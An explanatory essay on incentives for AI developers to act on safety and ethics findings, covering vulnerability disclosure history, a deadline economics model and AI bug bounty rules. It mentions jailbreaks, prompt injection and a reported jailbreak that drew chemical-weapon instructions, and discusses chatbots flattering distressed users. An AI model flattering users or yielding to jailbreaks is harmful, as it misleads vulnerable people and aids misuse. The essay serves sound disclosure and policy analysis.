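# Incentives for AI developers to act on safety and ethics findings about their own products

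## What counts as a finding, and the steps from a finding to a fix

Companies that sell AI systems keep learning about problems in them long after release, through their own tests, outside researchers, user complaints and occasionally news reports. They tend to fix ordinary security flaws, the sort every software company has. They more often dispute, postpone or decline to hear evidence that a model behaves harmfully, treats people unfairly or is bad for its users, especially when a fix would reduce revenue or delay a launch. This difference is partly due to money and partly because the software industry has had decades to set up forms, inboxes and dedicated staff for security reports.

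### The terms

A *finding* is evidence, from inside or outside a company, that its product has a problem. It might be a bug report, an internal test result, an academic paper or many similar complaints. It can be wrong, so somebody has to check it.

A *security vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone breach a system's confidentiality (who can read its data), integrity (who can alter it) or availability (whether it works when people need it). The standard example is a flaw that lets one customer read another's data. The CVE programme, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, uses nearly the same definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that many of the bias reports discussed in the news don't meet this definition. In these cases nobody has broken in, and the system may be running as its makers built it.

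A *safety finding* shows that a product can cause serious harm, through its own behaviour or through misuse. An *ethics finding* shows that a product treats people unfairly, deceives them or works against their interests. Many findings are both. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, call a medical system with built-in biases unsafe, and a biased diagnosis can indeed injure someone.

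*Flaw* is the general term for vulnerabilities and for safety and ethics problems, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. Cattell and colleagues define it more narrowly, as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under their definition, a developer can exclude a problem by how it writes the scope, and behaviour the developer wanted is not a flaw, however bad it is for users. They propose an independent panel to settle disputes, and a way to widen the scope to common uses the developer did not foresee. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, which makes it harder for a developer to exclude problems this way.

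An *incident* is an event in which a flaw has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly distinguishes an "AI incident", in which harm has happened, from an "AI hazard", in which it plausibly could. The OECD counts human rights violations as harms, so discrimination can qualify.

The boundary between security and safety causes the most trouble. Lin and colleagues draw it by intent, with security covering deliberate attacks and safety covering unintended harm. A *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, resembles a security problem because the user attacks the safeguards on purpose. But it also resembles a safety problem, because no data leaks and the worry is what the user does with the answer. Lin and colleagues say that misuse often falls under both. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce,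 a group that evaluates AI systems, puts "universal" jailbreaks, the broadly applicable ones, under security and most other weaknesses in safeguards under "behavioral flaws". OpenAI (2026) runs two *bug bounties* (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope), one for security and one for safety, and staff reroute reports between them.

Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability also requires that a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. Problems without such a fix are classed as behavioural flaws, so it is close to a tautology that developers fix security vulnerabilities more readily. Comparisons of fix rates between the two categories need to account for this.

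*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes security from safety by the standard used to judge each. A system's owner writes its security policy, and staff can check the system against it. Safety depends on how much risk a society will tolerate, which an owner can't decide alone.

### Who produces findings

Internal testers and researchers are usually best placed to find problems, since they can examine a model before release and may have records of how people use it. Outside researchers mostly work with the product as customers get it. Auditors examine a product or a company against stated criteria, with whatever access they have secured. Journalists collect and publish cases. Users run into problems in daily use and generally don't know whether anyone else has. Regulators open inquiries, and some can demand documents.

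AI tools now find flaws too, at least in ordinary software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports on OpenAI's five-stage plan for getting such flaws fixed, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### The steps, and where a finding can stop

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates between people who find vulnerabilities and software makers. Its standard account of the process, *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, runs from discovery through reporting, validation and prioritisation, and remediation to public awareness and deployment. The list includes deciding how soon to fix a valid problem, but has no separate step for deciding whether to fix it. With findings about a model's behaviour, whether to fix the problem is often the main dispute. A more useful list for AI products is discovery, report, triage,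 decision, fix, a check that the fix worked, and disclosure.

Problems go undiscovered when nobody looks for them, or when people look at the wrong scale. Machine-learning systems routinely make mistakes, so a developer learns little from a single bad answer. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email has limited use, and even thousands of misses may change nothing, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter is valuable. Unfairness is harder to spot, because a user who gets a poor answer can't see the better one somebody else got.

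The finder then has to tell someone. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, and concluded that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and people post many jailbreaks on social media instead. An employee can report more directly, but a manager may not pass the report on.

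*Triage* means deciding whether a report is valid, how severe it is and who must deal with it. Triage can fail when there are too many reports. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, described machine-generated reports swamping security teams and burying a serious flaw. Problems can also be hard to reproduce, since a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google's staff can't reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is in error, or the problem occurs about once in a hundred tries. For reports of an attacker's text hijacking a user's AI agent, OpenAI's safety bounty requires that the attack work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would fail that test but still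 do damage across a large number of users.

A company can dismiss a finding about error rates by replying that the system is operating within its normal parameters, and Cattell and colleagues warn that outsiders may have no way to verify the claim. Most reports of any kind don't lead to a change. Google received over 140 reports in its first year of paying for bugs in generative AI, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox put the rate across Google's wider bounty programme at about the same level.

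Once a report passes triage, someone with authority over the product must decide whether to act on it. They can instead accept the risk, ask for more evidence or leave the problem for the next model. The decision is easy when the report shows a leak of customer data, but harder for model safety issues. OpenAI wrote on its page at Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bug bounties for companies, that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The developer must then decide whether to fund an open-ended project, possibly at the expense of something customers want.

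A company can act on a finding in several ways. A patch changes the ordinary code around the model, retraining changes the model itself, and a filter blocks certain inputs or outputs without changing the model. The company can also add a warning, change or remove a feature, delay a launch, or withdraw the product. Cattell and colleagues add another option, redefining the model's purpose, which can close a report without changing the model's answers. Retraining is slow. Google asks people to send complaints about a model's content through the feedback button in the product, and Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the remedy is long-term safety training across the whole model. A fix can also create a new problem. Lin and colleagues describe a cycle in which a safety patch opens a new way around the safeguards, and the work starts again.

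Somebody should then check that the fix worked. In CERT/CC's scheme the reporter does this, which for a software bug means repeating the steps that triggered it and confirming that they no longer do. Fixes to a chatbot are harder to check because users can't readily see which version is answering them and, as Brown and Jaycox note, a problem may disappear and reappear as training changes. Rare problems are harder still. If a bad answer turns up once in a hundred tries, twenty clean tries are weak evidence of a fix, because they would happen about 82% of the time without one (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Getting that figure below 5% takes about 300 tries. Few volunteers will run that many, so in practice they often have to rely on the company's word that the fix worked.

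The last step is disclosure. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the company first and publishes once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Google pays only finders who give it time to fix the flaw, though Brown and Jaycox add that "we buy bugs, not silence". Many findings never get this far. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, whose models may well have the same flaw. One exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed six new incidents of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and updated its framework for reporting them, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*. When the finder is a journalist, the company may begin triage only after the story is published.

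### Three invented findings

Imagine one company with one popular chatbot. Three findings reach it in the same month.

- Finding A: a bug shows one customer's chats to another.
- Finding B: the model flatters its users, some of them in distress, and users like it.
- Finding C: the model gives worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect.

All three resemble real cases. A is a security vulnerability, and it becomes an incident as soon as somebody reads a stranger's chat. On 26 December 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, reported to Meta that users of its AI chatbot could view other people's private prompts and answers. Meta deployed a fix on 24 January 2025 and paid him $10,000, according to TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (2025). Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private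 conversations* (2025) also describes a second case. The Meta AI app had a public feed of "shared" chats, and many people hadn't understood that strangers could see theirs. Meta insisted that this was not a bug. The two cases are much alike for the person whose chat is exposed, but the software broke its own rules only in the case Hodkasia reported.

B is an ethics finding, and also a safety finding where a distressed user could come to serious harm. Researchers call the behaviour sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. In a separate three-week trial, users of the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions slightly lower than users of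 the neutral one did, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent no less time with other people.

Removing flattery from a model can lower users' approval of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed one version of a model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, that version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Participants in their user studies nonetheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. Versions with extra flattery scored no better than the ordinary one, so a company might lose approval by fixing B but have none to gain by making it worse.

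C is an ethics finding, and the evidence for it is easier to dispute. For *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite multiple-choice questions in the grammar of six varieties of English, then compared the answers of three models, all small or by now old. On general-knowledge questions that GPT-4o-mini had got right in standard American English, accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points in African American English. Selecting only those questions exaggerates the drop, because accuracy on them could only fall. Across all the altered questions, the loss was 2.3 points. A company that wanted to dispute C could start with the gap between these figures. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is harder to dispute. It reports that six open-weight models (ones anybody can download) favoured standard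 English continuations even for text in African American English, but that result concerns wording and doesn't show that the answers get worse.

Why would the company fix A more readily than B or C, and what would have to change, inside the company or around it, for B and C to get the same treatment? The three are hard to compare because they differ in several ways at once. Nobody defends the bug in A, and engineers can tell when it is gone. B has satisfied users, and C can only be detected with statistics. Some of the gap might therefore persist even at a company with no money at stake.

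## How software companies came to fix reported security flaws

Software companies weren't always quick to fix bugs like finding A, the leak of one customer's chats to another. In the 1990s many of them ignored outsiders who reported security flaws, and some later threatened or took legal action. Hewlett-Packard threatened to sue the research group SNOsoft in 2002, after someone connected with the group published code that exploited a flaw in one of the company's operating systems. In 2005 the network equipment maker Cisco went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from speaking further about weaknesses in its routers.

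Software companies often found it cheaper to ignore a reported security flaw than to fix it. A patch takes engineers' time, customers suffer most of the damage from an attack, and customers who have never heard of a flaw can't complain about it. This took about 25 years to change, and much of the pressure came from people outside the companies, who set up a coordinator, deadlines and a shared catalogue of flaws.

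### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding CERT/CC, which has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities ever since, according to CERT/CC's *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. For its first decade, CERT/CC usually kept a flaw secret until the vendor (the company that makes the software) had a patch, so a slow vendor faced little pressure. Some researchers lost patience and published full details at once, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. This got vendors' attention, but it also showed attackers how to exploit a flaw before users could protect themselves.

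As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq in October 2000 that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets this period. Staff can publish earlier or later in special cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw, and they tell vendors their plans in advance. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits, meaning code that shows how to use a flaw. Publication would therefore warn users without giving attackers ready-made code.

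Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, made a 90-day deadline for fixing reported flaws familiar across the industry. The team applies the deadline to Google as well as its competitors. If the vendor releases a patch in time, Project Zero now usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch.

Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's deadline. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) found that vendors had fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. These reports came from experts and went mostly to large companies that knew Project Zero would publish, so the industry as a whole probably fixes fewer flaws and takes longer. The figures also don't show how long the same companies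 would have taken without a deadline.

### Names, scores and payments

Before 1999, security products often used different names for the same flaw, so customers could have trouble telling whether two warnings were about the same problem. That year MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, launched the CVE catalogue to give each publicly known vulnerability a single identifier. Customers could then cite the identifier when asking a vendor whether it had fixed a particular flaw.

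The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) followed in 2005. It rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker can exploit it and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Many companies use the score to set their repair deadlines. The formula doesn't measure the harms in findings B and C, the flattering chatbot and the worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect. In version 3.1, a flaw that affects none of the three properties gets a base score of 0, even if it harms many people.

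Bug bounties gave outsiders another reason to report flaws to the vendor. Netscape offered money for bugs in a test version of its web browser in 1995, but few companies copied it until Google began paying for flaws in Chrome in 2010. Microsoft didn't start paying bounties until 2013. A bounty also gives researchers written permission to test, and it creates a budget and staff within the company for reading reports.

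Bounties turned out to be cheap. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, found that Google had paid about $580,000 over three years for 501 flaws in Chrome, roughly what one full-time security researcher would have cost. That is good evidence that bounties find flaws at a low price. It says less about whether they make vendors fix flaws faster, because a company that pays for reports has usually already decided to act on them. (Bounties for AI behaviour work differently, and a later section covers them.)

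### Why a deadline speeds up a patch

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, worked out the economics of a deadline in a mathematical model with two decision-makers. One is a vendor that has just learned of a flaw. The other is a social planner, an organisation such as CERT/CC that acts in the public interest and decides when to publish. In simplified form, the model uses these quantities:

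- T is the day on which the planner will publish the flaw.
- τ is the day on which the vendor releases a patch.
- C(τ) is the cost of producing the patch by day τ. It falls as τ gets later, because rushed work is expensive.
- θ(τ, T) is the customers' total loss from attacks. It grows every day until the patch arrives, and it grows faster after T, when attackers no longer have to discover the flaw for themselves.
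- λ is the share of that loss, between 0 and 1, that comes back to the vendor through lost sales, support costs or a damaged reputation.

The amount λθ is the vendor's *internalised loss*, the part of the harm caused by its product that the company itself ends up paying for. The vendor chooses τ to minimise

V = C(τ) + λθ(τ, T),

while the planner wants to minimise the cost to everyone,

S = C(τ) + θ(τ, T).

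The vendor delays the patch as long as waiting another day saves more in patching costs than it adds to the vendor's share, λ, of the losses. Because the vendor ignores the rest of the losses, it typically waits longer than would be best for everyone. The planner can't write the patch or order the vendor to release it, but can control when the losses speed up by choosing T.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a patch on day τ costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by τ. Customers lose $4,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $36,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears a quarter of their losses. With no deadline, the vendor patches on day 60, when one more day of delay would save it $1,000 in patching costs and add $1,000 to its share of customer losses. The total of patching costs and customer losses is lowest if the vendor patches on day 30. If the planner announces that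 it will publish on day 30, the vendor patches that day, because each further day would cost it $9,000 and save it at most $4,000.

| Planner publishes on | Vendor patches on | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 60 | $300,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $260,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | $240,000 |
| Day 10 | Day 20 | $580,000 |
| Day 0 | Day 20 | $900,000 |

The table also shows why immediate publication is a poor policy in this example. The patch arrives on day 20 instead of day 60, but until then customers are exposed to every attacker who reads the announcement. The best deadline is just long enough for the vendor to meet it.

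Deadlines can also backfire when the vendor bears very little of the loss, because the threat of publication then gives it little reason to patch sooner. If its share in the example were 1% instead of a quarter, it would ignore a 30-day deadline and patch on day 100, and the total cost would be more than double what it would have been with no deadline.

Arora, Telang and Xu also considered two objections. The first, which vendors often raise, is that they need more time to make a good patch, but in the model a longer period doesn't always improve the patch. The second is that users may be able to protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature. Such workarounds let the planner publish sooner, because fewer users are unprotected. They can also raise the total cost, because users who can't apply them are harmed by the earlier publication.

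### Whether vendors respond as the model predicts

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested the effect of disclosure using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. In the paper's hazard model, disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects responded faster than companies that keep their code private.

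An earlier version of the work, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase in the chance of a patch on a given day at 137%, a factor of 2.37. It also estimated that instant disclosure brings the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the chance of a patch stayed the same from day to day, these two figures would mean that the average wait falls from about 50 days to about 21.

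Vendors were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The 2006 version suggests two reasons: CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors, and its technical analysis was valuable. CERT/CC may also have taken on the reports that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway.

The main result has the same problem: nobody chose at random which flaws to publish early, so the public ones may differ from those that stayed private. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyzes data that the researchers had released, taken from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The blogger's explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors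 fix those first.

The blogger adjusted for severity, year and type of vendor, but seems to have read the result backwards. The blogger concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to patch on average, or 63% longer in a revised version, which would still support the theory but with a much smaller effect. The analysis uses a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient normally means a higher chance of a patch at any moment, so the 35% would mean that vendors patched private flaws faster. At average severity, the coefficients also imply that vendors patched private flaws faster in 2001 and 2002 but more slowly in 2003. The blogger also called the quality of the first model "very poor".

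The 2010 paper deserves more weight than the blog post because it used a richer dataset and found consistent results in a second one. It is fairly safe to conclude that disclosure sped up patches, but the size of the effect is less certain. All of this evidence concerns the software industry of more than twenty years ago.

Investors gave vendors another reason to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (Telang and Wattal, 2007) found that a vendor's shares lost about 0.6% of their value on average when a vulnerability was announced. The fall was larger for severe flaws, for small vendors and for vendors in competitive markets. It was also larger when no patch was ready, as can happen when a flaw is disclosed at a deadline. But 0.6% is small compared with ordinary share price movements, and the study doesn't show that any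 executive sped up a patch because of the fall.

### What the law now requires

Legislators got involved late, and their first laws covered incidents. California's breach notification law, which took effect in 2003, required companies to tell people when an intruder had obtained their personal data. Every other US state later passed a similar law. Since 2018, the EU's data protection regulation has required companies to notify a regulator of most personal data breaches within 72 hours. Finding A would probably fall under that rule.

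Data breach disclosure laws raise the vendor's share of the loss, because a company that must announce a breach can't avoid embarrassment by keeping it secret. The laws seem to have had a modest effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared US states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that identity theft caused by breaches fell by about 6%.

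The EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends reporting from breaches to the flaws themselves. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, and cover hardware and software that connects to a network, including older products still on sale. Under the timetable on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers submit the reports through a single online platform to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform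 was running by mid-September, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

For now, manufacturers have to report only the flaws that attackers are using, and the new duty doesn't require them to fix those flaws. Rules on handling vulnerabilities apply from December 2027, when manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy, according to the *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty depends on what the manufacturer knows. A customer complaint or a news story can trigger the duty, but the manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for flaws. The Act has been in use for less than three months, too short a time to tell whether it speeds up repairs.

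### The flood of 2026

This system developed when finding a serious flaw took an expert days or weeks. Even then, companies were slow to fix flaws when no outsider was pressing them. The security firm Veracode reported in *State of Software Security 2025* that flaws in the applications it scans took an average of 252 days to fix, up from 171 five years earlier. That figure isn't directly comparable with Project Zero's 52 days, because scanners turn up many minor problems.

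AI tools have since made flaws much faster to find. In April 2026 Anthropic began letting partner organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The company wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws.

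By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counted only 97 confirmed patches, or 6%. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". The rate was low partly because Project Glasswing was less than two months old, so most of the reports had not yet reached the usual 90-day deadline. Lack of capacity was also a problem, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

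The experience of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, suggests that assessing reports can be a bigger bottleneck than fixing flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026, worn down by AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Reports kept coming without payment, and their quality improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that each one takes hours to days to assess, and that many describe real bugs that pose no security risk. Once he confirms a vulnerability, fixing it is usually quick. Paying finders more would therefore only worsen curl's shortage of time to assess reports.

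*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. This count doesn't measure the backlog of unfixed flaws, since vendors publish many flaws together with a patch. Large companies can speed up when they have to. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to install patches. But the hurry may have caused outages. Hendrix and Faler describe a week of them in November, at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator among others, which press reports linked to rushed patching. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, has seen signs that the surge in reported flaws has peaked there.

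AI also changes how long a deadline should be. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret protects users less than it did. In the model, losses before publication would therefore grow faster. If customers in the earlier example lost $16,000 a day instead of $4,000 while the flaw was secret, the vendor would patch on day 30 without any deadline, but the best date for everyone would move from day 30 to day 15. Some vendors are already speeding up. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle.

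### What made the system work

A good security report contains a proof that the vendor can run for itself. An engineer who follows the steps in finding A sees a stranger's chat and has little left to dispute. The patch is also usually easy, since it changes some code and removes nothing that customers want. Fixes for B and C would probably be harder on the vendor, because they would mean lost approval or retraining. In the model, a higher patching cost leads to a later patch, even from a vendor that takes the harm seriously.

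A neutral coordinator helps when the finder and the vendor don't trust each other. CERT/CC sells no product and collects no bounties, so a vendor can't easily dismiss it as a rival or a publicity seeker. It can also judge whether a vendor's request for more time is reasonable, which an angry researcher may be unwilling to do. A similar coordinator could handle findings about bias or flattery in AI models and set deadlines for them.

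The deadline would probably be weaker, though, because its force comes mostly from attackers. Once CERT/CC publishes a security flaw, criminals can use it, and customers lose more each day it goes unfixed. Jailbreaks are similar, since people who want to misuse a model can copy a published one. But attackers can't use the finding that a chatbot flatters people or gives poor answers to speakers of a minority dialect. In the model's terms, publishing such a finding leaves users' daily losses unchanged, so it can hurry the company only by increasing the share of those losses that the company bears, for instance because customers leave or a regulator opens an inquiry.

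## Which reports AI companies accept and answer

Many AI companies publish rules on which reports they accept, and these rules favour security flaws over findings about a model's behaviour. In 2026, however, several people said that OpenAI had dismissed ordinary security reports too.

### The published rules

For their USENIX Security 2026 paper, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the reporting rules of 264 companies that build AI products. They picked the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and checked company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines. They found no public reporting channel, not even an email address, for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address.

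Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. The researchers cut what these companies had written about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them labelled the same 100 passages separately to check the method, and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They also counted how often the rules accepted or excluded each type of flaw:

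| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a system's security goals, such as access to other people's data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model when it reads it) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a confident false statement) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

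The paper's text differs slightly from its counts, with 42% for harmful output in one place and 17% for hallucination in another.

The gap is wide, but it is based on few companies. If one more company accepted jailbreak reports instead of excluding them, the share accepting them would rise from 27% to 36%. The shares also leave out every company whose rules don't mention that type of report. Only three of the 264 companies explicitly accepted jailbreaks, and most of the rest had no rule on them. A company is most likely to write an exclusion when it keeps getting reports it doesn't want, so the exclusions may partly reflect which companies receive those reports.

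Some of the gap also comes from how the categories are defined. The first row describes the result of an attack, while "jailbreak" describes a method, so most companies would presumably treat a report of a jailbreak that exposed another customer's files as a data breach. "Harmful or insecure output" seems to combine dangerous or offensive text with cases where other software acts on a model's output without checking it, which is an ordinary security flaw. The 45% therefore probably overstates how willing companies are to accept reports about harmful text. Piao and colleagues estimate that just 5% of all the companies accept reports about content safety, meaning discrimination, toxic text and misinformation.

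Model extraction is a revealing case because companies accept reports of it even though it is specific to AI. The company bears most of the loss when its model is stolen. Pay doesn't seem to be a major obstacle once a company accepts reports of AI flaws. Of the 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less.

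Finding A, the leak of one customer's chats to another, would qualify under all nine sets of rules that mention access to data. The study has no category specifically for finding B, the flattering chatbot. A few companies might accept finding C, the worse answers to speakers of a minority dialect. The travel search site Skyscanner even gives testers a sample query for detecting bias.

The study's data end in August 2025, and the rules have been changing fast. At that time, OpenAI sent reports about model behaviour to a separate channel that paid nothing, but it has since opened its safety bounty.

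Piao and colleagues also compared the rules with 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%. The researchers write that most public incidents concern content safety, but these two groups total 41%, which makes content safety the largest category rather than a majority. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a security flaw that a company fixed quietly. The comparison shows that companies exclude many of the problems the public complains about, but it can't show which problems do the most damage.

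### The reasons companies give

In the rules that Piao and colleagues read, eight companies excluded AI flaws because the finder couldn't show enough impact, usually on security. Seven called the behaviour expected, five said finders couldn't reproduce such problems reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they had no way to patch the problem. Google also justified excluding jailbreaks by saying that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

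The complaint about reproducibility is partly justified, but a company can often check things that the finder can't. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how Uzonyi reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT had shown him what looked like a stranger's medical information. The first reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible". After Uzonyi sent further reports, OpenAI reopened the case, found a real flaw that occurred "only in narrow conditions", fixed it and paid him $2,000. The report eventually received the highest priority rating. OpenAI didn't confirm that the information belonged to a real person.

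A chatbot can invent a convincing medical record, so a reviewer who runs the same prompt again may still not know whether the first answer leaked a real one. Uzonyi argues that staff should compare the text with the company's own records before closing such a report. That check takes time and many reports will be false alarms, so the advice seems right to me only for some reports, such as those with specific names and dates.

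The argument that users are attacking only their own session works for a person who tricks a chatbot into swearing. It fails when the chatbot's answer helps someone hurt other people, as instructions for a weapon would. It also doesn't fit a chatbot that flatters its users, because the harm may stay within the session but the user hasn't attacked anything.

Companies have a stronger case when they say they can't fully fix a problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. But it also advised putting more emphasis on measures that limit the damage and telling users about the flaws, and a company needs reports to do both. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, also dispute Google's claim that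 fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. They say developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave has seen some of this work directly because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, but he and Barton-Cooper are also campaigning for better reporting channels.

"Expected behaviour" is the weakest reason for rejecting a report. It is reasonable for a single hallucination, but as a general rule it would let a developer dismiss finding B by saying it trained the model to be agreeable.

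### What happens after a report arrives

A company's scope rules show which reports it is willing to accept, but the flaws it fixes can be quite different. The rules of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws, yet the company patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Conversely, wts.dev's *How I "hacked" ChatGPT Atlas... and why it wasn't patched* describes OpenAI's staff as kind and communicative about a bug in the company's web browser that they left unpatched. The researcher blames Chrome's security policy, which excludes attacks from within a user's own computer.

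Some reports get no answer. xAI, now SpaceXAI, tells people in its bounty rules to report problems with its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and enclosed evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say he received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, and one case is weak evidence of how it treats other reports. But this was about as serious as safety findings get, and he had used the channel the company recommends.

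Google's reporting channel is hard to use. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button in its chatbot, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method that had produced it. Google did not confirm that it had received the complaint.

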